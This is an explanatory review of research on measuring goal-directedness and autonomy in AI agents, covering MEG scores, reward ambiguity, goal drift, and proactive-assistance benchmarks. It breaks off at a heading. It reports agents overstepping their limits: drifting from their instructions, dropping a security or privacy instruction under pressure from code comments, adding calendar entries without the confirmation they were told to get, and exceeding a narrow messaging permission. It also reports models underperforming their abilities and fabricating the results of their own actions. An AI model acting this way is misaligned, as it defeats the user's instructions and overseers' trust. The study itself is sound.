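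The set Π_U contains the predictions we are allowed to use. A mouse may want cheese and still be bad at finding it, so the set covers every possible level of success. For each level, it contains the most random policy that achieves that level, meaning the one with the highest entropy. Choosing this policy means assuming nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does.

Suppose that the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that the mouse can smell which. There is no ice this time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The allowed predictions then have the form:

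probability of going to the cheese = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The number β represents how well the mouse pursues the cheese. At zero it moves at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always finding the cheese. Now take a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms throughout:

1. The best prediction has β = log 2, because 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.
2. The average log-probability of that prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.18 − 0.32 = −0.50.
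3. A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, and log 0.5 = −0.69.
4. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

We can predict a perfect mouse with certainty. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score has three properties they wanted:

- **Rescaling makes no difference.** If the cheese is worth 2 instead of 1, and missing it is worth −2, the best prediction has half the β and is otherwise the same. An older method would have found the mouse more goal-directed simply because someone had written down bigger numbers.
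- **The score has limits.** It is 0 for a system that acts at random, and it can't exceed the sum of the logarithms of the number of options in each decision. A system reaches that maximum if it always makes the best choice and no other policy does as well.
- **It is zero if the system can't affect the outcome.** If the mouse gets cheese whatever it does, every policy is equally successful. The most random one is a coin toss, so assuming that the mouse wants cheese predicts nothing.

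The rock in the pipe scores zero because it has only one option, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. If a room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, a thermostat that always makes the right choice scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse.

### Awkward results

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because we can predict it perfectly by assuming that it pursues the cheese with a negative β. This follows from the result about rescaling, which also covers multiplying the utility function by −1.

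| Probability of going to the cheese | Score | Score with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues defend the result by arguing that the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeds or fails by accident. A mouse that misses the cheese every time is clearly responding to it. They suggest making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, as in the last column, but kept the simpler version. Without the negative sign, the thermostat connected to the air conditioner would still score 0.69 for keeping the room comfortable, because it makes the wrong choice every time.

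Larger problems also allow larger scores. Suppose the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time faces four separate choices like the first. Its score rises from about 0.19 to about 0.77, which is more than the perfect mouse gets for one choice. This makes sense if the score measures the amount of evidence for a goal, since four trials provide more evidence than one. But we can't use the scores to compare systems that did different tasks. Dividing each score by the highest possible score for its task would help here, because the 80% mouse would then get 28% in both cases.

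An easier goal lowers the score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares in which a program has to reach a goal while the wind blows it towards a cliff. With one goal square, the best policy scored 37.8. When they added three more goal squares, the best policy scored 18.9, because more policies did well and success was therefore weaker evidence that a policy was pursuing the goal.

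A computer also searched for the utility function that best predicted the program's behaviour. The resulting score barely changed, going from 34.3 to 35.4, because the program kept heading for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the official one. The search can miss the best function, which is why its score for one goal square was lower than the 37.8 for the official goal.

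If we search for a system's goal using utility functions that can refer to its own actions, we can always find one that rewards the system for doing exactly what it did. Every policy without randomness then gets the maximum score for goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the variables that the utility function can use, and they note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. A low score can also mislead, because the system may have been pursuing a goal that the researchers didn't measure.

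The score also can't always separate a goal from a means to it. If the mouse's movements affect whether it eats only by changing which square it is on, the mouse will score at least as high for reaching squares as for eating. Kenton and colleagues' test can tell these apart, because the experimenter makes the square irrelevant to the cheese and checks whether the mouse still adapts.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a broader version of this problem in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or any food, or it might want to stop another mouse from getting the cheese. They also doubt that the measure can handle two mice competing for the same cheese, since each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. They conclude that nobody can measure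 goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a chosen model fits a system. But once researchers state their variables and utility function, anyone who repeats the calculation should get the same answer, so the score is not merely a matter of opinion.

### One behaviour, many goals

All these difficulties arise because the same behaviour can fit many different goals, a problem researchers first met when they tried to infer goals from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher starts with the policy and looks for the reward function, rather than the other way round. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that a large set of reward functions will fit any observed policy.

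*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the simplest example, a reward function that always returns zero. A mouse earns nothing whether it runs to the cheese, runs in circles or sits still. Because no behavior could earn more, all three are optimal. We could therefore say that anything is perfectly pursuing this "goal".

MEG handles this case well, because if every policy earns zero, the only allowed prediction is a random guess and every system scores zero. But other ambiguities remain. Suppose we give the mouse an extra point for each step towards the cheese and deduct one for each step away from it. The extra points add up to the same total on every route from its starting square to the cheese, so the best route stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies which changes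 to a reward function leave the best policies unchanged.

The ambiguity gets worse if the system may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the right planner. For a mouse that always runs to the cheese, we could say:

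- it wants cheese and is good at getting what it wants;
- it hates cheese and always does the opposite of what would serve it best;
- it wants nothing, and its planner sends it to the cheese regardless.

Watching the mouse in more mazes won't show which explanation is right, because each can fit whatever the mouse does next. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Two minus signs turn a description of a mouse that loves cheese and plans well into one of a mouse that hates cheese and plans badly, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. Because human biases take a long time to describe, they expect some absurd explanations of human behavior to be simpler than the sensible one. This part of their argument isn't a full proof, since simplicity depends on the language we use to write the explanations.

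Beliefs add another ambiguity. A mouse that goes left may want cheese and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid cheese and believe it is on the right. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every system, however simple, fits at least one description in terms of goals and beliefs, though the description may be trivial. Usually it fits many. They regard this as a strength of their theory, because Dennett also thought that we choose whether to describe a system this way.

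We can learn more from a system's behaviour if we already know something about it, such as its goal. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that covers this case. Suppose a program chooses between two drugs to cure patients, and which drug works depends on a hidden gene. An experimenter varies how common the gene is and tells the program each time. How common the gene is when the program switches drugs shows what its choices imply about how well each drug works. If the program chooses well under enough changes of this kind, we can infer from its behaviour an approximate causal model of everything that matters to its goal. But Levine adds that we can't infer both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions.

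Armstrong and Mindermann think people make such assumptions about one another all the time, for example that others are fairly good at getting what they want. We have some reason to assume the same of a thermostat, because we know somebody designed it to keep rooms warm. The assumption is harder to justify for a system whose goals emerged during training, since training may have produced something its developers did not intend.

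A researcher could look inside the system instead. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't store their goals in a form we can read directly. The experiment is limited, because networks that sort points into groups hardly have goals, and a different method of reading them might have worked. Researchers still have a reason to look inside. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a capable system with the wrong goal may behave well because good behaviour serves that goal.

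## Do language-model agents pursue the goals they are given?

In most tests so far, language-model agents have worked towards the goals people set them. But many used less of their ability than the goal called for, and on long tasks some drifted towards a different goal. Success depends on both how good an agent's abilities are and how fully it uses them, so researchers had to separate the two to find this out.

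### Success and ability

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe a common measure for agents that navigate to a destination. A failed run scores 0. A successful run scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, so an agent that travels 20 metres to a door 10 metres away scores 0.5. The agent may have been unable to find the shorter route, or it may have been able to but didn't look. The score is the same in both cases, although only the second would suggest that the agent wasn't fully pursuing the goal.

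Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared each model with what that same model could have done:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's own abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each have to build the tallest tower they can from two of several blocks:

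| | Random choice | Best with its own abilities | Actual tower | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 cm | 17 cm | 16 cm | 0.5 |
| Model B | 15 cm | 16 cm | 16 cm | 1 |

The towers are equally tall, but model A is better at measuring blocks and could have built a taller one, while model B built the tallest tower it could.

Everitt and colleagues used a task like this one. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and a model could ask for a block's height as often as it liked. Each measurement had a typical error of about 10%, so repeating it gave a better estimate. They worked out the best attainable result as follows:

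1. They gave the model the single job of estimating one block's height, and recorded its errors.
2. In a simulation, they took the blocks from a real tower task and added one of those errors to each true height.
3. They picked the two blocks that now looked tallest and added up their true heights.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the average.

In a second task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. A third task added building the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the model's choice and a 20% chance that a distracting Wikipedia passage would appear. The last task combined all of this with measuring. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks.

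Most of the models performed below their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then started building without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores.

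A model's score often didn't match how well it did the task. No model did the third task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they did about as well as their separate skills predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole job, but they did no better than the other models at the larger task, so their scores were lower.

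The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it still performed well below its ability.

The method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small jobs. If the model held back effort there too, the method would underestimate its ability and therefore overestimate its goal-directedness. A model can also score low because it is pursuing a different goal. Developers may have trained it to keep its output short and finish promptly, and measuring each block only once serves that goal.

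### Later evidence on gathering information

Everitt and colleagues tested these models in March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. The tests excluded reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because those models often made up the results of their own actions.

Studies from 2026 suggest that agents still gather too little information, although the studies measured how much agents explored, not how much of their ability they used. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed models in unfamiliar environments with no task except to learn as much as possible in 100 steps. One small model, Qwen3-4B, covered 28.5% of what the researchers had marked as worth finding, but only 18.8% after training on specific tasks. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) offers the explanation that developers usually optimise agents to finish a task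 in as few steps as possible.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent assigned each of 50 jobs to one of two other agents, one of which was better. The agents typically settled on one partner within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that keeps trying both partners until it has enough evidence mostly ended up with the better one, so 50 jobs were usually enough to identify it.

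Agents' own statements are a poor guide to whether they will explore. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly reasoning models expressed an intention to explore, and compared the ratings with what the models then tried. The ratings did not correlate with two of the three measures of exploration, and correlated only weakly with the third. Gemini 1.5 Pro's failure to use its own advice fits this pattern.

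### A model in a maze

Mazes make goal-directedness easier to study because a computer can work out the best move from every square. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move to a goal square one step at a time. The model received the whole maze as text, so it didn't need to explore.

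In grids seven squares wide, about 97% of the model's moves were on a shortest route, but in grids fifteen squares wide only 79% were. None of its moves were wrong in grids without inner walls, while about a third were wrong in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

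The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its wrong moves in these mazes were towards the key. In another set of mazes, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key.

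Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text that keys lead to progress, as they do in many games. The useless key is a little like sugar pellets that experimenters have made unattractive to a rat. The drop from 100% to 17% suggests that the model usually fetched the key to open the door, while the remaining 17% looks more like habit.

### Looking inside the model

A system that makes a wrong move may still be pursuing its goal but have misread the maze. Arghal and colleagues checked for this with probes. A probe is a small, separate program that researchers train to predict some fact from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text. One probe received the activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing.

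The best probe identified around 70% of squares correctly. Its map was blurred and showed little detail about the walls, but even in the largest grids its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Just before the model answered, this probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model had reasoned, the probe was less accurate on the next move but could sometimes predict further ahead. It got the first five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

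The researchers then judged the model's moves against the map the probe had recovered instead of the true maze. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the true maze were right on that map. Many errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The figure is probably too high, because there were only four possible moves and some would have matched a slightly wrong map by chance.

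Probes can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activations in a single layer, where the probe had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all the layers together, and only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. It is therefore unclear whether the map that the probe found guides the model's moves.

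Even if it does, having a map with the goal marked on it isn't the same as having that goal, because a model trying to avoid the goal square would also need to know where it was.

### What observers can't settle

Rajcic and Søgaard's point that one behaviour can fit several goals also applies to language models. If a model measures each block once, its goal may be to build the tallest possible tower, which it is pursuing badly, or to build a reasonably tall one quickly, which it is pursuing well.

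Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside an agent would help. Two systems can pursue the same goal with different internal workings, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse could find cheese by searching for anything yellow, and even a perfect reading of its brain would then show only the search for yellow. They cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task without needing to represent the particular goal. They would rather watch agents interact in realistic simulations, although they admit that a simulation can become outdated as people find new uses for agents.

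They accept that measures like these can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They also think that adjusting for ability could help with some of their strange cases, such as a stone that supposedly wants cheese but can't move. The stone's best result equals its random result, so the formula divides by zero and gives no score, which seems right. Everitt and colleagues measured how fully a model used its abilities for a goal that a person had stated. That is a narrower question than what the model really wants, but it is often what the user needs to know.

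A more precise objection concerns prediction. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that always picks the treatment it expects to work best. Suppose we know its goal and have seen how patients with good and poor blood pressure respond to both treatments, and suppose the AI's beliefs match everything we have seen. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Two different sets of beliefs about how the treatments work would fit all the evidence so far:

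| Share of patients who do well | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen so far, on either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, on the first set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, on the second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% |

The two sets of beliefs agree about the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already good. They disagree about how the other 60% would respond if the second drug improved their blood pressure, which nobody has seen. An AI with the first set of beliefs will choose treatment B for the new patients, and one with the second set will choose treatment A. We can't tell from an AI's past choices which treatment it will choose.

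Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in a changed setting of this kind. Ruling out a choice is easier if the new condition was already common in the old setting. If the AI knows only that something has changed, and not what, the observer can't rule out any choice. Prediction is also harder if the AI's real goal only resembles the one the observer thinks it has. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, they can't infer anything from the AI's past behaviour about what it will choose in the new setting.

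However, these results concern what an observer can be certain of, and a prediction can be reasonable without being certain. Observers also become less uncertain when they see the system in more settings or know something about what causes what in its world. For the block-building scores, a similar ranking on four tasks is therefore some evidence about a fifth, but no guarantee.

### Drifting from a goal

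Most of these tests are short. On a long task, an agent may gradually move away from the goal it started with, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this with a simulated investment fund. The agent had standing instructions, for example, to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every quarter it bought and sold shares, while receiving emails and news reports that pushed it towards the other aim but never included an order to change.

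All four models tested drifted from their goals to some degree. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version of the test. In that version, the agent first had to pursue the opposite aim, as a means to its real goal, and then switch back. Agents failed more often by keeping shares they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

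Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Filling the record with meaningless text of the same length produced much less drift, so length wasn't the main cause. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with nonsense produced more drift, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, so it is only a plausible guess.

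Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured drift on a scale from 0 to 1:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total budget

A fund with $8 million in the right shares and $2 million in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2. Under the original pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. Many carried on drifting, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. In one version, several models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly but kept the old shares. GPT-5-mini did much better when told explicitly that the budget included shares the fund already held, so some of the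 apparent drift may be a misunderstanding.

Inherited drift, which could matter in practice when one agent continues another's work, also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, models were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but were pressured to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed their instructions, and most recovered better after taking over from GPT-4o mini than they had in the investment test.

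An agent can also depart from its instructions because they conflict with something it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming jobs in a row. In one experiment, the instructions told the agent to save time by not rechecking a user's login before sensitive operations, while comments in the code contained arguments for better security. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth job it was breaking it in every run. It showed no such drift when the instruction was to favour security and the comments contained arguments for speed.

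The agent drifted from its given goal but still seems goal-directed, because it moved steadily towards something else. Drift can also make an agent less cautious. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes gave up an instruction to protect privacy when code comments argued that the full data were more useful. Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone who can add comments to a company's code could steer its agents in this way.

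Drift from a goal is hard to catch because each step can look reasonable. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that many current agents make a plan and check their work before finishing, but a final check may find the problem only after the agent has wasted much of its effort. It proposes a second agent that watches for drift and corrects it during the task.

### Wrong goals and inconsistent errors

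When an agent fails, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or no steady goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to tell these apart by giving models the same task at least 30 times. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has what statisticians call bias. A model whose answers scatter has variance. The two add up to the total error:

error = bias² + variance

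Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and measured the share of the error that came from variance. This share grew the longer the models reasoned or acted. Harder questions take longer, but that explained only part of the increase. On the same question, the runs in which a model happened to reason for longer were less consistent, though about equally accurate. In one family of models, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

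Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they accept that consistent errors could dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing in training. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of a goal, because a model with a false belief about chemistry will give the same wrong answer every time without pursuing anything. The coding agents that drifted did so in a consistent direction, towards security. The two results are compatible, because comments in the code pushed those agents towards a rival goal, and nothing in Hägele and colleagues' tasks did.

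## What would show that a system acts on its own initiative?

In nearly all experiments on how well language-model agents pursue goals, a person set the task, so the results can't show whether an agent would have done anything unasked. An assistant that rebooks a cancelled flight before its user has read the airline's email seems to have acted unasked. But people mean at least four things when they say that a system acted "on its own", and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. Lassiter and Bent, for example, describe autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, which could mean without supervision, without instructions or without a goal from outside.

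### Four meanings of "on its own"

A system may be able to work without supervision, meaning nobody approves or corrects its steps. To test this, we can record every approval, correction and takeover during a set of jobs, then repeat the jobs with nobody allowed to step in. If the system does just as well the second time, it didn't need the supervision.

The assistant may also have chosen the means, for example by picking the flight and deciding to reserve a seat before the fares went up. We can test this by blocking the usual route and keeping the goal the same. If the airline's website is down and the assistant finds another way to book, it chose that way, unless somebody had already suggested it. A hint in the prompt, such as a sample conversation in which an assistant books through a travel agency, would make the result much weaker evidence.

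A third possibility is that the assistant started without a request. We can test this by removing the possible prompts one at a time. If the assistant does nothing when the airline's email doesn't arrive, an event started it. If it ignores the email once we delete the standing instruction "keep my travel plans on track", it was carrying out an old request. A timer could also have started it, since a programmer may have set the assistant to check the mail every ten minutes.

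Finally, the assistant may have formed a new final goal, one it pursues for its own sake. Suppose it starts collecting loyalty points because they make rebooking easier, and the airline then ends that benefit. If the assistant knows this and keeps collecting points at its user's expense, it may now want the points themselves. It may also be repeating a habit, like the heavily trained mice that kept pressing a lever after pressing began to delay their drink. Finding new ways to get points when the old ways stop working would be better evidence of a goal.

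A system can run without supervision, choose its own steps, or start without a request, and it may do one of these without the others. A program that backs up a computer every night may run unsupervised for years without choosing anything. A coding agent that has to ask before every command may still choose every step. "Pro-activeness" in Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 definition is closest to starting without a request, though a system can also take the initiative in pursuing a goal that someone else gave it.

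Several of these explanations apply to a case in *GenericAgent* (2026), in which an agent worked overnight without supervision or a specific task and selected its own jobs. The session began because the software detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent chose its jobs from built-in routines for patrolling the system and improving itself, under a policy that ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes. It therefore chose some of the means, but its designers had supplied the purpose.

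To judge whether a system acts on its own initiative, it is more useful to ask how much of an action the trigger explains than whether there was a trigger. Suppose an airline's email prompts an assistant to choose the one flight that would still get its user to a wedding. The email explains why the assistant acted that morning, but not why it chose that flight. A test that required action without any cause would be too strict, because no program could pass it. People would probably fail it too, since they get up because of alarm clocks and eat because they are hungry.

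### How long do agents work between interventions?

Developers' figures on independence mostly measure how much people supervise a system. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds, and OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without anyone intervening.

The two companies counted different things, so we can't compare their figures directly, even though agents look far more independent in OpenAI's. A stretch of work in Claude Code can end because the agent has finished a small job, so the 45-second median doesn't mean that someone had to intervene that often. OpenAI sorts tasks by how long they would take a person, and an agent might finish a three-hour task in ten minutes. To compare products, we would need the number of interventions per task, for the same tasks and with the same permissions.

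Neither figure is much evidence of who starts the work. A programmer can ask an agent for a new feature, go to lunch and come back an hour later to find it done. The agent worked without supervision, but it would never have started without the request.

### Hiding a need in the material

Researchers who study proactive assistance usually hide a need in a simulated person's messages and files, then check whether the system notices it. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a user with a half-finished shopping list whose roommate texts that they are out of soap. The user doesn't ask for anything, but a good assistant would offer to add soap to the list.

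*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) divides acting on initiative into searching for problems that nobody has specified, identifying a particular one, and resolving it. An assistant can fail at any of these stages. The best systems tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, completed all three 40% of the time.

Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, also hid information about what the assistant was allowed to do. A calendar entry for a trip might lead it to a database that shows which supplies are missing, and to a file on who may authorise purchases. The assistant might then be justified in sending a reminder but not in buying anything. The 400 scenarios cover four kinds of need, which a trip abroad can illustrate:

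- a dependency, which is something missing that a future activity requires, such as a valid passport;
- a blockage, which stops something already under way, such as a card that the hotel declines;
- a risk, which is a bad outcome that hasn't happened yet, such as missing a connection because of a storm;
- an opportunity, which the traveller could ignore without losing anything, such as a free upgrade.

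### Useful and needless help

An assistant that finds a need can still help too early or do too much. One that proposes something every minute will find many needs, but it will also annoy the user. Nathani and colleagues used another language model to play the user, who could accept or reject each proposal. They measured how often the assistant made a proposal, how often the user accepted, and whether the user's goal was achieved.

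Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a proposal on 13% of its turns, and the simulated user accepted 78% of them. GPT-5 made proposals more than twice as often, and the user accepted 70% of them. The best models achieved the user's goal in about 42% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at least once in four attempts on 61% of the tasks, but all four times on only 18%. These models date from late 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

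In HALO, twenty human annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, with one annotator for each response. At a given moment in a scenario, the model could do nothing, draw the user's attention to something, prepare something such as a draft, or carry out an action with outside effects. Annotators accepted a model's decision to do nothing if the situation called for restraint. If they rejected a response, they recorded whether it was too early, too late, inadequate or excessive.

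The table gives results for five of the models, as percentages of all their responses.

| Model | Did nothing | Acceptable | Too early | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 | 73 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32 | 70 | 11 | 8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 4 | 65 | 21 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Under 1 | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 30 | 28 | 17 |

The two best models did nothing much more often than the others, and this was usually the right choice. Across all ten models, 61% of the rejected responses were too early, excessive or both. Pei and colleagues also compared two Gemini models at 623 identical moments. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its responses were acceptable 15 points less often. It is therefore easier to get a model to act on its own than to get it to choose the right time to act.

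Models also had to respect narrow permissions. In one scenario, a family's stored authorisation allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same rule but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive. Most people who didn't know about the rule would find the longer message more helpful.

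These judgements depend partly on taste. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that some users would welcome help that others find intrusive, and that their annotators had broadly similar backgrounds. A language model wrote the scenarios and people checked them, so the results don't measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary life.

### Timing and trust

A single response can't show what happens when an assistant oversteps repeatedly. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) simulated periods of seven to ten days in which earlier actions affected later events. Some opportunities had passed or no longer mattered, so the right response was to do nothing. Claude Opus 5 did best at finding needs and doing useful work, with an average of 65 out of 100. It went as far as the user wanted, whether preparing, suggesting or carrying out an action, only 52% of the time. It put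 urgent work first in 52% of cases, and every other model did so in fewer than 20%.

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people to judge written examples of proactive help. In one, a user tells an agent to always get her confirmation before adding language lessons to her calendar. The agent obeys at first but later adds a lesson without asking. The lesson is suitable and the slot is free, so this does no harm. In examples like this, average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent began ignoring the user's wishes, and rose by only 1.27 when an agent began respecting them again.

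Timing made an even bigger difference. Participants accepted correct help only 27% of the time when it competed with their current work, but accepted help prepared overnight 98% of the time, even if they had to correct it in the morning. They were reading about imaginary agents, and might react differently to finding mistakes in their own work.

Doing tasks well and anticipating needs are separate abilities. *π-Bench* (2026) used 100 tasks with unstated needs spread over several conversations, and found a clear difference between completing a task and being proactive. It also found that earlier conversations helped agents work out what users wanted later.

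None of this shows that a model would start work unprompted. In HALO, the test software prompts the model at chosen moments. In Nathani and colleagues' simulation, the assistant gets a turn after each of the user's actions, and its designers have given it the job of looking for ways to help. The models decide whether and how to help, but someone else decided that they should be looking. Such behavior is enough for a product, since a user who installs an assistant wants it to look for problems, but it is weak evidence of initiative in any stronger sense.

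### Activity during a task and between tasks

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) tries to measure whether systems do anything when nothing prompts them. It scores a system from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: thinking without being prompted, keeping memories and an identity over time, responding to its surroundings, dealing with people, creating things, understanding itself and forming goals. At level 0 a system is inert, at level 2 it follows fixed rules or schedules, at level 4 it starts actions from its own internal state, and at level 5 it sets and revises its own goals. Each dimension gets one score for when the system is working with a user and another for when it is idle.

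A system has to pass the Idle-Gap Test to reach level 4 when idle. The evaluator removes all user requests, scheduled triggers and outside events, then watches for activity that comes from the system's internal state. Sending a daily summary at 8 a.m. is only level 2 because a schedule triggers it. Rebooking a flight in response to an airline's email could be level 3 because an outside event started it, but the response depended on the situation.

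| System | Average score while working | Average score while idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion program | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Pro | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The three systems built to carry out tasks (Hermes, Manus and Claude Code) were fairly independent during a task and mostly inactive between tasks. Schedules triggered whatever they did between tasks. This distinction is useful because an agent that can do a week's work on request might never start any work unprompted.

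The scores are much less reliable than the distinction. Presgraves, an independent researcher, was the only rater and also built Airi, the system with the highest scores. Airi's scores are based on about eleven months of direct use, while the other systems' scores are based mainly on public documents. Nobody has checked whether other raters would agree. Presgraves discloses all this and warns that averaging the levels assumes the gaps between them are equal.

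The rating also depends on how the rater treats timers. Airi has an internal clock that wakes it regularly, which looks like a schedule. Presgraves argues that a clock doesn't count as a trigger if it only gives the program time to run and the program's internal state determines what it does. A rater who rejected this argument would give an idle Airi no more than a 2 on the affected dimensions. The argument is reasonable, since a human heartbeat doesn't make everything a person does scheduled, but it is hard to apply to language models. If a timer wakes a model every hour with the instruction to write about whatever is in its memory, nobody can predict the text from the timer, because the text comes from stored notes. But a programmer supplied the instruction to write.

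### FIT-Eval

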